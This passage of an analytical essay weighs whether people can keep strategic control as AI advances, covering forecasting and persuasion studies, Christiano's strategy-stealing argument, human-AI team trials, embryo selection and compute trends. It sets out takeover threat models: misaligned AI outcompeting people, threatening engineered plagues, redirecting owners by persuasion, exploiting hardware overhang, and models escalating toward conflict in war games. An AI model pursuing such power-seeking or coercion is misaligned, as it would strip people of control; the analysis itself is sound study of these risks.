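Long-term planning may also matter less if conflicts speed up. In the book chapter *AI as Strategist*, RAND Corporation researcher Mazarr (2026) imagines governments relying on AI models that mostly play against other models. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategic scenarios and had them respond to one another. The experiments suggested that such a contest could involve dozens of moves a day, and that even models that identified the risk of escalation could slide towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, but it raises the possibility that people could remain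 better strategists and still lose control because the situation had changed by the time they made a decision.

### Who leads in each skill

Weinstein-Raun's threshold concerns the human groups that are best at real-world strategy, and none of these studies included them. The team of Metaculus professionals comes closest, but only for forecasting. The table below therefore compares AI with the strongest people tested so far, who may be much weaker than the strongest people available.

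| Skill | Who leads | Evidence | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling and predicting people and groups | Roughly level at the top; AI ahead of ordinary managers | Wilson: professional forecasters and the best bots practically tied. Csaszar and colleagues: the best model ranked ventures better than managers did, and probably better than investors | Choosing which questions matter; predicting how a particular opponent will react to one's own moves |
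| Social skill | AI in text conversations with strangers; level when held to human speed and length | Hackenburg and colleagues: AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers | Negotiation, delegation and coalition building with people; persuading someone with strong reasons to resist |
| Planning and gaining resources over years | People, on limited evidence | Allen and McDonald: leading models of late 2025 did worse than average MBA students. Kirgis and colleagues: experts rejected the research that agents produced | Any real plan lasting years; the newest models in business simulations; the best human strategists on the same task |

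## Whether AI assistance or human enhancement can keep people level

Most studies that compare people with AI don't let the people use AI. In a real rivalry they would have its help, and within a few decades they might also have enhanced brains. If either kept human groups level with machines in the abilities that decide who is in control, the second premise of the closing-window argument, that machines will overtake people in those abilities, would be false.

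### Copying a rival's strategy

The best-known argument that AI assistance could keep people level borrows an idea from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

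Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to AI. Suppose AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. Under the assumption, for any strategy these systems could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that gains similar influence. People could then split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people keep 99% of it. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. He adds that the influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later.

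Ways of gathering resources are the easiest to copy. If an AI makes money through a clever investment, an AI that works for people can make the same investment and give them the profits.

The conclusion depends on both sides' resources growing at the same rate. If the AI's resources grew by 10% a year and people's by 5%, the AI would need about 99 years to go from 1% of the total to half. If the AI's resources doubled every year instead, it would need about seven years. So a large lead in resources gives people time, but they keep the lead only if their strategy is about as good as the AI's.

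The 99% is also just a starting assumption. One reader of the essay agreed that people with that share would probably keep it if they had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals and weren't fighting one another, but couldn't see how they would reach that share. The reader worried more about people deploying AI systems without solving that problem, in which case the systems would probably get most of the resources.

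### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build smart AI without being able to give it their own goals. If every smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would work very well for someone who wanted paperclips but terribly for everyone else. The argument therefore only describes how people might fare once they had solved the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that reliably does what people want.

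Human goals may also be harder to serve. AIs with precisely defined goals could write down an exact compromise and act as one efficient coalition, while people have to run shared projects through slower institutions. People also want things besides influence. In Christiano's example, if an AI spends all its resources on shaping the future and people spend a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He considers this a one-time loss and thinks the majority might recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers.

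Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the comments. An AI that defers to people will carry out their mistakes, and people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the user would ask the AI for influence to use later and let it work out how to get that influence, rather than give it a narrow instruction such as starting a car company. This makes the human side more competitive, but the user then has to trust a plan they can't understand, like the board that hires Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive.

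Several of the other failures come from human vulnerability. An AI that doesn't need a living environment can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people can't make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. People are also vulnerable to persuasion. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. The owner could refuse to talk to anyone except under strict controls, but few people would agree to live that way. This failure looks more serious now that AI has out-argued champion debaters, although the AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded months later.

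A small group can also gain by being willing to lose everything. If 1% of agents threatened to destroy the world unless they received half of it, the other 99% would have no matching threat. One reader pointed out that an AI with 1% of the resources might simply eliminate everyone else, especially if nobody knew it existed.

Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption and treats it as a plausible default. Wei Dai suggested treating it as something people should work to make true. That seems more useful, since people could address many of the failures in advance, for example by protecting themselves against plagues and tracking which AI systems exist.

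### Whether better tools keep raising the bar

A reader commenting on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* observed that Weinstein-Raun's threshold moves as people get better tools, so AI might never cross it, however powerful it became. Weinstein-Raun didn't mind this, and replied that human strategic ability changes over time anyway, as it did when crowdfunding let people coordinate in new ways. The reader then called keeping ahead of AI perhaps the most obvious solution.

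Weinstein-Raun doubts this plan because strategy stealing also works in reverse, so an AI can raise money from a crowd or consult another AI just as people can. If each side can copy the other's tools, the outcome depends on what else each side has. People have their own judgement and, at least at first, most of the world's resources. Another reader expected the first strategic agents to have only a limited advantage, because people would use many other AI capabilities against them. That is plausible as long as human judgement improves on what the AI would do alone.

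### Human–engine chess teams

A comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post about keeping up with AI, describes a sequence called "cyborg periods". In each field, people are stronger than AI at first, then a person working with an AI is stronger than either, and finally AI alone is strongest.

Chess is further along this sequence than most fields. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which both players consult a computer during the game. In 1998 he drew such a match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of humans and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, although some rival teams included grandmasters. The amateurs were far weaker players than their programs, but they were good at deciding which positions to examine and which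 program to trust.

It is much less clear when human partners stopped adding strength. A proper test would set a team against the same engine on the same hardware, but tournament entrants bring different computers and preparation. Frequent draws also make a small advantage hard to detect. If a team draws 90% of its games against the engine alone, wins 6% and loses 4%, its expected score is 0.51 per game, and it would need about 1,000 games to show that the edge was probably not luck. Anyone who names a particular year when humans stopped being useful in chess is therefore relying mostly on impressions.

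The gap in skill suggests that the human contribution is now tiny. If Carlsen would score one point in 56 games against Stockfish, a person who overrules it is nearly always wrong. But a weak partner can still help by knowing one thing that the machine has not learned. A novice who knew about the ring attack could have helped KataGo avoid most of those defeats.

### Trials of human–AI teams

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The AI systems were much weaker than current ones. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so the researchers could compare the team with people alone and with whichever did better alone.

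They report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a normal curve, a *g* of 0.64 takes an average performer to about the 74th percentile.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
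| Same, when the task was to choose between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, when the task was to create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the pair did together. The most relevant results, in the last two rows, are that working together helped when people were better at the task and hurt when the AI was better.

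In one set of experiments, people and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI's advice.

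Explaining the AI's advice or stating how confident it was made no significant difference. This is discouraging for Barak and Edelman's AI adviser, which is supposed to keep people in charge by explaining its advice. Dividing the work better between people and AI might help more. Only three experiments assigned each a separate part of the task in advance, and their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but too uncertain to rely on. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the analysis left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where a team would be most useful.

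The 2026 Kickstarter study fits the pattern, since combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a worse ranking than Gemini's alone.

If this holds for strategy, keeping people in charge puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose a human group and a hostile AI have equally good software, but the group insists on making every final decision. The group will then be slower and perform somewhat worse than its own AI would alone. It could make up for this by starting with far more resources, or it could make fewer decisions itself. But each decision that people hand over makes them more dependent on an AI they may not be able to check.

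### The case for making people smarter

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prefer not to depend on such an AI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an article on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out their alternative. They think the alignment problem is solvable in principle, but that present-day humans can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks good. They compare today's researchers to the alchemists, who kept believing they were close to turning lead into gold. People can usually recover from errors like that, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to recover from an error with a superintelligence.

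Yudkowsky and Soares see two problems with asking AI to solve alignment. An AI smart enough to solve it would be smart enough to be dangerous, and people would have no way to check its answer. Smarter humans, however, would share most of our emotions and motives, and people have at least some ability to tell who is kind. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. The same website's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that even if such people couldn't solve alignment, they might design better treaties and institutions, or speed up medicine and science enough to leave less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

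*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives what it calls a three-line proof that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably reduce the risk of extinction. It argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible one. The first premise is open to doubt, because a less intelligent humanity might never have invented nuclear weapons or AI. Smarter people might also build a superintelligence sooner.

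The plan to enhance human researchers therefore needs a halt to AI development. If Anyone Builds It says that enhancement is not a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers would probably fail under the pressure of an arms race. They would need years or decades, and their task would be to make better use of the time before a superintelligence exists, not to outthink one.

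After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Rosenberg (2016), in *Are we destined to be out-played by A.I.?*, called for a large effort to increase human intelligence so that people could keep pace with AI. He preferred "hive minds" of networked people to implants or gene therapy, because a group made of people would keep human values. However, AI systems can form networks too. Rosenberg also has a commercial interest in the idea, as the founder of a company that organises such groups.

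### Embryo selection

The best-studied form of enhancement is to create several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), estimate each one's future intelligence from its genes and implant the one with the highest estimate. The expected gain over choosing at random is:

gain = *i*(*n*) × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs among one couple's embryos, and *i*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos should be. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) summarises the calculation in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which sets *σ* at 7.5 IQ points. For ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54, so the gain would be about 11.5 points. For 100 embryos, it would be only about 19.

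A lower *σ* is easy to justify. About half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among siblings, so if genetic tests explain a share *h*² of the variation in IQ, *σ* is 15 × √(*h*²/2). *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts *h*² at 33% or more with 2016–2017 methods, which makes *σ* about 6.1 and the gain from ten embryos about 9 points. The essay calls this an upper bound because real predictors capture less. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports a more sceptical simulation, with a heritability of only 0.14 within families. At that value, the same formula would give a gain of about 6 IQ points, even with a perfect predictor.

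Small average gains can still produce many more exceptional people. If IQ follows a normal curve, about one person in 31,000 scores above 160. Among children whose average was 11.5 points higher, about one in 1,600 would. But if only 1% of children came from selected embryos, the total number of people above 160 would rise by only about 18%. The normal curve is also least reliable at such extremes.

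Shulman and Bostrom accordingly expect modest effects in the first generation and larger ones over several. Iterated embryo selection would fit many generations into a few years:

1. Test a set of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

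Ten rounds would take about five years. If each round added 11.5 points, the total would be 115, though the real figure would be lower because selection gradually uses up the useful variation. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that genetic technologies might eventually make new people smarter, on average, than anyone who has ever lived. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Iterated embryo selection*.

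A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, another EA Forum page, estimates that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. A child from an embryo selected in October 2026 would reach that point between about 2047 and 2052. Repeating the selection over five years would delay this by five years, even if the technology worked today. The page argues that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk if AI took 40 or 50 years to become dangerous. The commenter replies that this argument is much weaker if AI arrives sooner.

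### Gene editing and brain implants

Selection can only choose among the embryos a couple produces, but editing can change several genes in the same embryo. *Embryo editing* considers one variant that a study had linked to a difference of about half an IQ point. Gains from different edits could add up, so 15 points would take about 31 edits of that size. This assumes that each edited variant causes the difference. Many variants linked to IQ are only near the ones that do, and changing those would have no effect.

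Editing an embryo involves the same wait of 20 years or more. Editing adults' brain cells or connecting their brains to computers would avoid the wait, but both ideas are at a very early stage. The brain implants patients have received so far mostly restore lost abilities, such as controlling a cursor or communicating, which is far from making a healthy researcher better at solving problems. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* describes its survey of methods as "hypothetical" and its piece on brain–computer interfaces as "speculations". *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares the options in a table of admittedly made-up numbers.

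### Objections to enhancement

Extreme forecasts are the weakest part of the scientific case. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) describes hopes for average IQs in the 300s or higher. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it is unclear what a score of 300 would mean. Nobody knows whether genetic effects measured in ordinary people would keep adding up that far.

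The essay also argues that greatly enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. One reason to take this seriously is that developers can test an AI and retrain it within weeks, while decades might pass before anyone knew what a new kind of human was like as an adult. As a partial answer, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest enhancing people slowly and only modestly, so that their brains and emotions stay close to ours. They accept that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power, and would want visibly altruistic people working in a well-designed institution. But the more modest the enhancement, the less likely these researchers are to solve a problem that the best researchers alive have failed to solve.

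The main ethical charge against enhancement is eugenics, which Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes against Yudkowsky and Soares in its headline. Enhancement also raises a question of consent, since parents and funders would create children partly to do a dangerous job the children never chose. In a passage quoted in *Choose the best of your virtual children*, Shulman and Bostrom themselves note that repeated selection would leave children less closely related to their parents. The process would also need many donors, or extra selection against harmful genes, to avoid the effects of inbreeding.

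Public approval of testing embryos for intelligence was low, ranging from 13% to 28% in the older surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who reject enhancement can still support a halt to AI development and argue about the rest later.

### Comparing the two routes

| | AI assistance | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it helps | Already available | 20–25 years for selected or edited embryos; unknown for adults |
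| Size of gain | Grows with each new model, but people contribute less as AI overtakes them | Roughly 6–11 IQ points at best from choosing among ten embryos; much more if repeated selection works |
| Could an AI use the same improvement? | Mostly yes | Not directly |
| Main requirement | AI that people can trust | A long halt or delay in AI development |

The third row is the best argument for enhancement, and it is why Weinstein-Raun, in the comments on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, made an exception for changes to humans themselves. But this protection is incomplete, because an AI could learn from whatever enhanced people published and could hire or persuade some of them, as Cortés found allies among the peoples he was conquering.

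An AI also has its own, much faster ways to improve. According to the comment on *We have to Upgrade*, the main obstacle to upgrading people is that silicon is faster than living tissue. Each new generation of enhanced people would also take 20 years to grow up. Developers can release several new AI models in a year, so enhancement could keep people level only if AI development had almost stopped.

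## What faster hardware contributes

Computers improve much faster than any programme of human enhancement could improve people. Writers who argue that time is running out often cite Moore's law as the reason, but better chips are only one source of the growing computing power behind AI, and it is far from clear how much each increase in computing power improves AI's abilities.

### Moore's law in 2026

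Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed the pattern in 1965. In a passage quoted in Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore’s Law*, he wrote that "complexity for minimum component costs" had grown by roughly a factor of two per year. He meant the number of components on a chip at which each component was cheapest to make, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He later slowed it to a doubling about every two years, which is the version people use now. If a chip has *N*₀ transistors today, a chip made *t* years from now should have:

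N(t) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/2)

That is growth of 41% a year, or 32-fold in a decade.

People also use the name "Moore's law" for growth in computing speed, or in the computing power a dollar buys. These measures once rose together, but they no longer do. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that the trend in serial speed (how fast a processor completes steps one after another) broke down in 2004, while the number of transistors per square centimetre stayed on trend. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has since declared the law dead.

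AI developers have nevertheless kept getting more computing power for their money at about the old pace. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That range includes Moore's 41%. Smaller transistors are only part of the reason. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman also credits designs specialised for AI and more compact number formats.

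Hardware gains are uneven from year to year but steadier over longer periods. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. All these figures use the peak performance on a chip's specification sheet, and real programs often get much less.

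### Why Bostrom thinks faster hardware is harmful

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that faster hardware is probably bad for humanity overall. *Superintelligence 27*, another post from the reading group on his book, summarises his reasons. Superintelligence would arrive sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Plentiful hardware would also let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built.

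Bostrom also worries about hardware overhang, which is computing power that already exists when the software to exploit it arrives. If the first program as capable as a person needs 1,000 chips and the world already has ten million suitable ones, the number of copies could go from one to 10,000 without anyone making another chip. If the world had only 2,000 suitable chips, a third copy would require making more. A sudden jump would give people less chance to respond and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could access. He sees one possible benefit in a fast transition, which is that a single power is more likely to end up in charge.

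His last reason is that cheap hardware lets small projects compete, and he expects them to be less careful about safety. So far, small projects have not been able to compete in building the most advanced systems. The cost of training these systems has risen much faster than chips have become cheaper, so only a few very rich companies can afford it. Small projects benefit later, once the same result has become cheap to achieve.

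Kenzi Amodei, who discussed the chapter with the post's author, agrees that Bostrom's conclusion is probably right but disputes two of his arguments. The first is that people face little danger while they wait for AI, so delay does little harm. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step towards spreading through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations like ours. A power-seeking AI is unlikely to be the cause, because it would spread through space and be just as visible as its makers would have been. On this reasoning, people should worry more about dangers that come before AI, and a longer wait increases their exposure to those dangers.

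One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread into space. Another thought the hard step was the origin of cellular life, in which case we have already passed it. Amodei's argument depends on a disputed way of reasoning from our own existence, and it seems too speculative to guide decisions about chips.

Bostrom accepts that hardware has done a lot of good, including by making the internet possible, but suggests that people may now have enough of it for such purposes. Amodei's other objection is that someone in the 1800s could have said the same about machines and would have been wrong. Slowing hardware down would mean losing unforeseen benefits, though this doesn't show that the loss would outweigh the risk.

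### Whether AI is mainly a software problem

Faster chips matter less if nobody knows what to run on them. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected in 2010 that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would require new insight and would not yield to Moore's law (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

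If so, Bostrom's worry about early arrival is much weaker, but his worry about overhang is stronger. Chips would keep improving until researchers had the insight, and by then there would be what Yudkowsky and colleagues call a "glut of hardware" on which to run many fast copies.

Since then, most progress has come from using more hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) describes the story as "dominated by scale" and reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Researchers also needed new ideas, but most of the ones that succeeded made good use of more computation.

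The distinction between hardware and software has also become less clear. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that training turns computation and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". A developer with enough chips can therefore produce some of the software that the Singularity Institute thought would take insight. Hardware and algorithms can also substitute for each other when a program runs. For example, a worse algorithm on more hardware can play Go as well as a better one on less.

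Because developers already use enormous clusters for training, the hardware overhang takes a different form. Fewer chips are idle before a breakthrough, but running a model takes far less computation than training it, so once training ends, the same cluster can run a great many copies at once.

### Four sources of growth

Writers often run together four quantities that grow at different rates.

| Quantity | What it measures | Growth per year |
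|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | Computing power per dollar | 1.49× |
| Cluster size | Computing power at the largest site | About 2.2×, if current plans hold |
| Spending | Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | How much less computation the same result needs | Estimates from about 3× to 60× |

The figure for clusters comes from comparing the largest current site with the largest planned one. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit, and Meta's Hyperion should have the power of 3.7 million by January 2028. Higher spending pays for bigger clusters, among other things, so multiplying all four rates together would count some of the growth twice.

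Spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year and the price-performance of chips grows 1.49-fold. Together these give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold annual growth in training computation. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending and a quarter from better chips. The computation used in the leading training runs has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. An increase of that size takes less than six years at fivefold a year, but it would take 23 years if budgets stayed constant and chips improved by 49% a year.

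Moore's law therefore contributes much less to recent progress than its fame suggests. Spending also can't keep growing at this rate for long. If a training run cost $1 billion today, the equivalent run in four years would cost $150 billion. Growth in total purchases of AI chips may already be slowing. In constant dollars, the sales that Epoch AI could price rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, but they grew only 56% over the final year.

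### What a $100 million result costs later

Algorithmic efficiency has the largest effect on who can afford a given capability. If the computation needed to train a model with that capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $100 million/*r*^*t* after *t* years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after two years | Cost with chips also improving 1.49× a year |
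|---|---|---|
| 3× | $11 million | $5 million |
| 6× | $2.8 million | $1.3 million |
| 60× | $28,000 | $13,000 |

At the low rate, a well-funded start-up could reproduce the model after two years. At the high rate, a hobbyist could do it.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Low estimates tend to measure how much less computation a model needs to predict text equally well. Higher ones compare scores on tests of ability, so they also count gains from better training data and from the extra training that developers give a model afterwards. The choice of test matters too. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level chosen. Those figures are for using a model, not training one, but estimates for training also depend on such choices.

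The highest estimates describe catching up, because they are based on the cheapest model that matches a score an expensive model has already reached. The cheaper model's developers may have copied published methods or trained it on the earlier model's answers, while the leading developer has no one to copy. A small model may also match a large one on a particular test but on little else.

If costs kept falling 60× a year, the $100 million model would cost $463 after three years and less than $8 after four, which is absurd. Some of the largest savings, such as those from cleaning up bad data, can be made only once. So 60× may fairly describe how fast the cost of a particular old result fell, but it is a poor guide to how fast the most advanced systems are improving.

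### From chips to brains

To work out how many minds a given amount of hardware could run, we need to estimate how much computation a brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Another starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. The brain's energy supply puts an upper limit on the estimate, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Yudkowsky calculates that 20 watts, roughly what a brain uses, allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second.

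Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. An H100 performs about that many at its peak, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. By this estimate, a cluster of 200,000 H100s would have the peak computing power of about 200,000 brains, but that number varies greatly across the range of estimates he considers.

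| Operations per second for one brain | Carlsmith's assessment | Brains in a 200,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the plausible range | 20 million |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the plausible range | 2,000 |
| 10²¹ | Less than a 10% chance that more is needed | One fifth of a brain |

The calculation doesn't show that such a cluster could replace 200,000 people. By Carlsmith's figures, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already had the capacity of about 400 brains in 2020, and nobody could make it do the work of one. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has all the memory it needs and can move data fast enough, which is often untrue. One researcher's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strengths of its connections. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy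 at every time step.

The figure also leaves out learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times as many. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, developers have far more computation than a brain uses, but their training methods are much less efficient than a brain's learning. That would leave a lot of room for better algorithms, and so for a hardware overhang.

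Computing power can be used to run minds faster instead of running more of them. The same cluster might in principle run 200 minds at a thousand times human speed. Speed is valuable because some work has to happen in order. Yudkowsky points out that Intel can't produce new generations of chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers, because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. Neurons fire so slowly that whatever a person does in one second can involve at most about 100 steps in sequence, while a processor from 2013 could perform about a billion in the same time.

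Thinking faster helps only where thinking is the bottleneck. Faster physicists would still have to wait for particle accelerators, and faster astronomers for telescope time, while mathematicians would get almost the full benefit. Strategy involves both thinking and waiting. A fast planner could work through thousands of options between two meetings, but it would still have to wait for the people at the meetings to decide.

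The capacity to run copies of an AI is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that over a year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### What computing power buys in skill

In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten warned against assuming that exponential improvement in hardware means exponential improvement in ability. He gave the example of chess, where the Elo ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially.

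Felten applies this to machines that design better machines. Suppose their rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of their intelligence *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × log *I*

Intelligence then grows with time *T* roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, so there is no explosion. Bostrom's model of self-improvement, in which ability grows a thousandfold within 18 months, differs mainly in assuming that each gain makes the next one easier. Neither Felten nor Bostrom measured whether it does. Felten admits that nobody can know whether designing machines is like chess, though he finds it very plausible.

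Chess supports his view less clearly than it seems to, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore improving exponentially against any fixed opponent, as people would be in a conflict with machines.

Whether current AI is progressing linearly or exponentially also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while METR's task time horizons have doubled every few months, though both describe much the same systems.

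Chess illustrates the returns to faster hardware. Yudkowsky notes that as computing power grows exponentially, an unchanged chess program looks ahead a linearly increasing number of moves, and its Elo rating seems to rise linearly too. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power adds 50 points. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, or 500 points, so the program would score about 95% against its former self. On a fixed budget, chips whose price-performance doubles every 1.7 years would add about 29 points a year. A fivefold increase in computing power each year, the current rate for AI training, would add about 116.

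Better software can improve play even more than faster hardware. Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of around 2700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3202 at 2.4 billion operations a second. At 50 points per doubling of computing power, the slower hardware should have lowered Rybka's rating by about 115 points, but its rating was about 500 points higher. Its software therefore added about 615 points, equivalent to about 12 doublings of computing power, or a factor of several thousand. The comparison is rough, because Deep Blue's speed figure leaves out its special chess chips and the two ratings come from different pools of opponents.

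Other fields show a larger role for hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributed at least half of the improvement in each to computing power. Each extra unit had only a tiny effect, but computing power in these fields had grown by 38% to 145% a year since 1990. The share attributed to computing power includes the changes to algorithms needed to use the extra power, so it doesn't completely separate hardware from software.

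In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compares an AI that invests its gains in further improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if each produces more than one. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. If it had reached 1.0006 without the small share of neutrons that arrive late, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

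For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If the number is below one, progress fizzles out, as it would if every gain in performance took exponentially more computation. If it is slightly above one, AI speeds up the economy gradually and people have some chance to react. If it is well above one, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is realistic, partly because human evolution didn't need exponentially longer periods to produce each substantial gain in intelligence. But he also lists many historical growth curves and finds that they follow no single law. His comparison explains why the outcome could depend heavily on the exact value of this number, which nobody knows.

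Moore's law could become part of this loop. If human researchers double computing speed in 18 months, researchers who run on those faster computers should need only nine months for the next doubling, and four and a half for the one after. If this continued, speed would become infinite after 36 months. That is physically impossible, but it is reasonable to expect faster researchers to make faster progress.

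Even so, Yudkowsky no longer expects Moore's law to matter much at that stage. He thinks better algorithms would contribute more, and that an AI would spread to existing computers instead of waiting for a factory to make new ones. On this view, the pace of chip progress matters mainly beforehand, because it affects how much hardware is already available for an AI to use.

### Power, memory and factories

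Anyone who needs more hardware than already exists has to wait for it to be built. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If a site with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s uses a gigawatt, it uses about 670 watts for each H100's worth of computing. A brain uses 20 watts, so at Carlsmith's central estimate a machine needs over 30 times as much power as a brain to do the same amount of computing. This is a limit of current engineering, and Yudkowsky estimates that even the brain uses about a million times more energy than the physical minimum.

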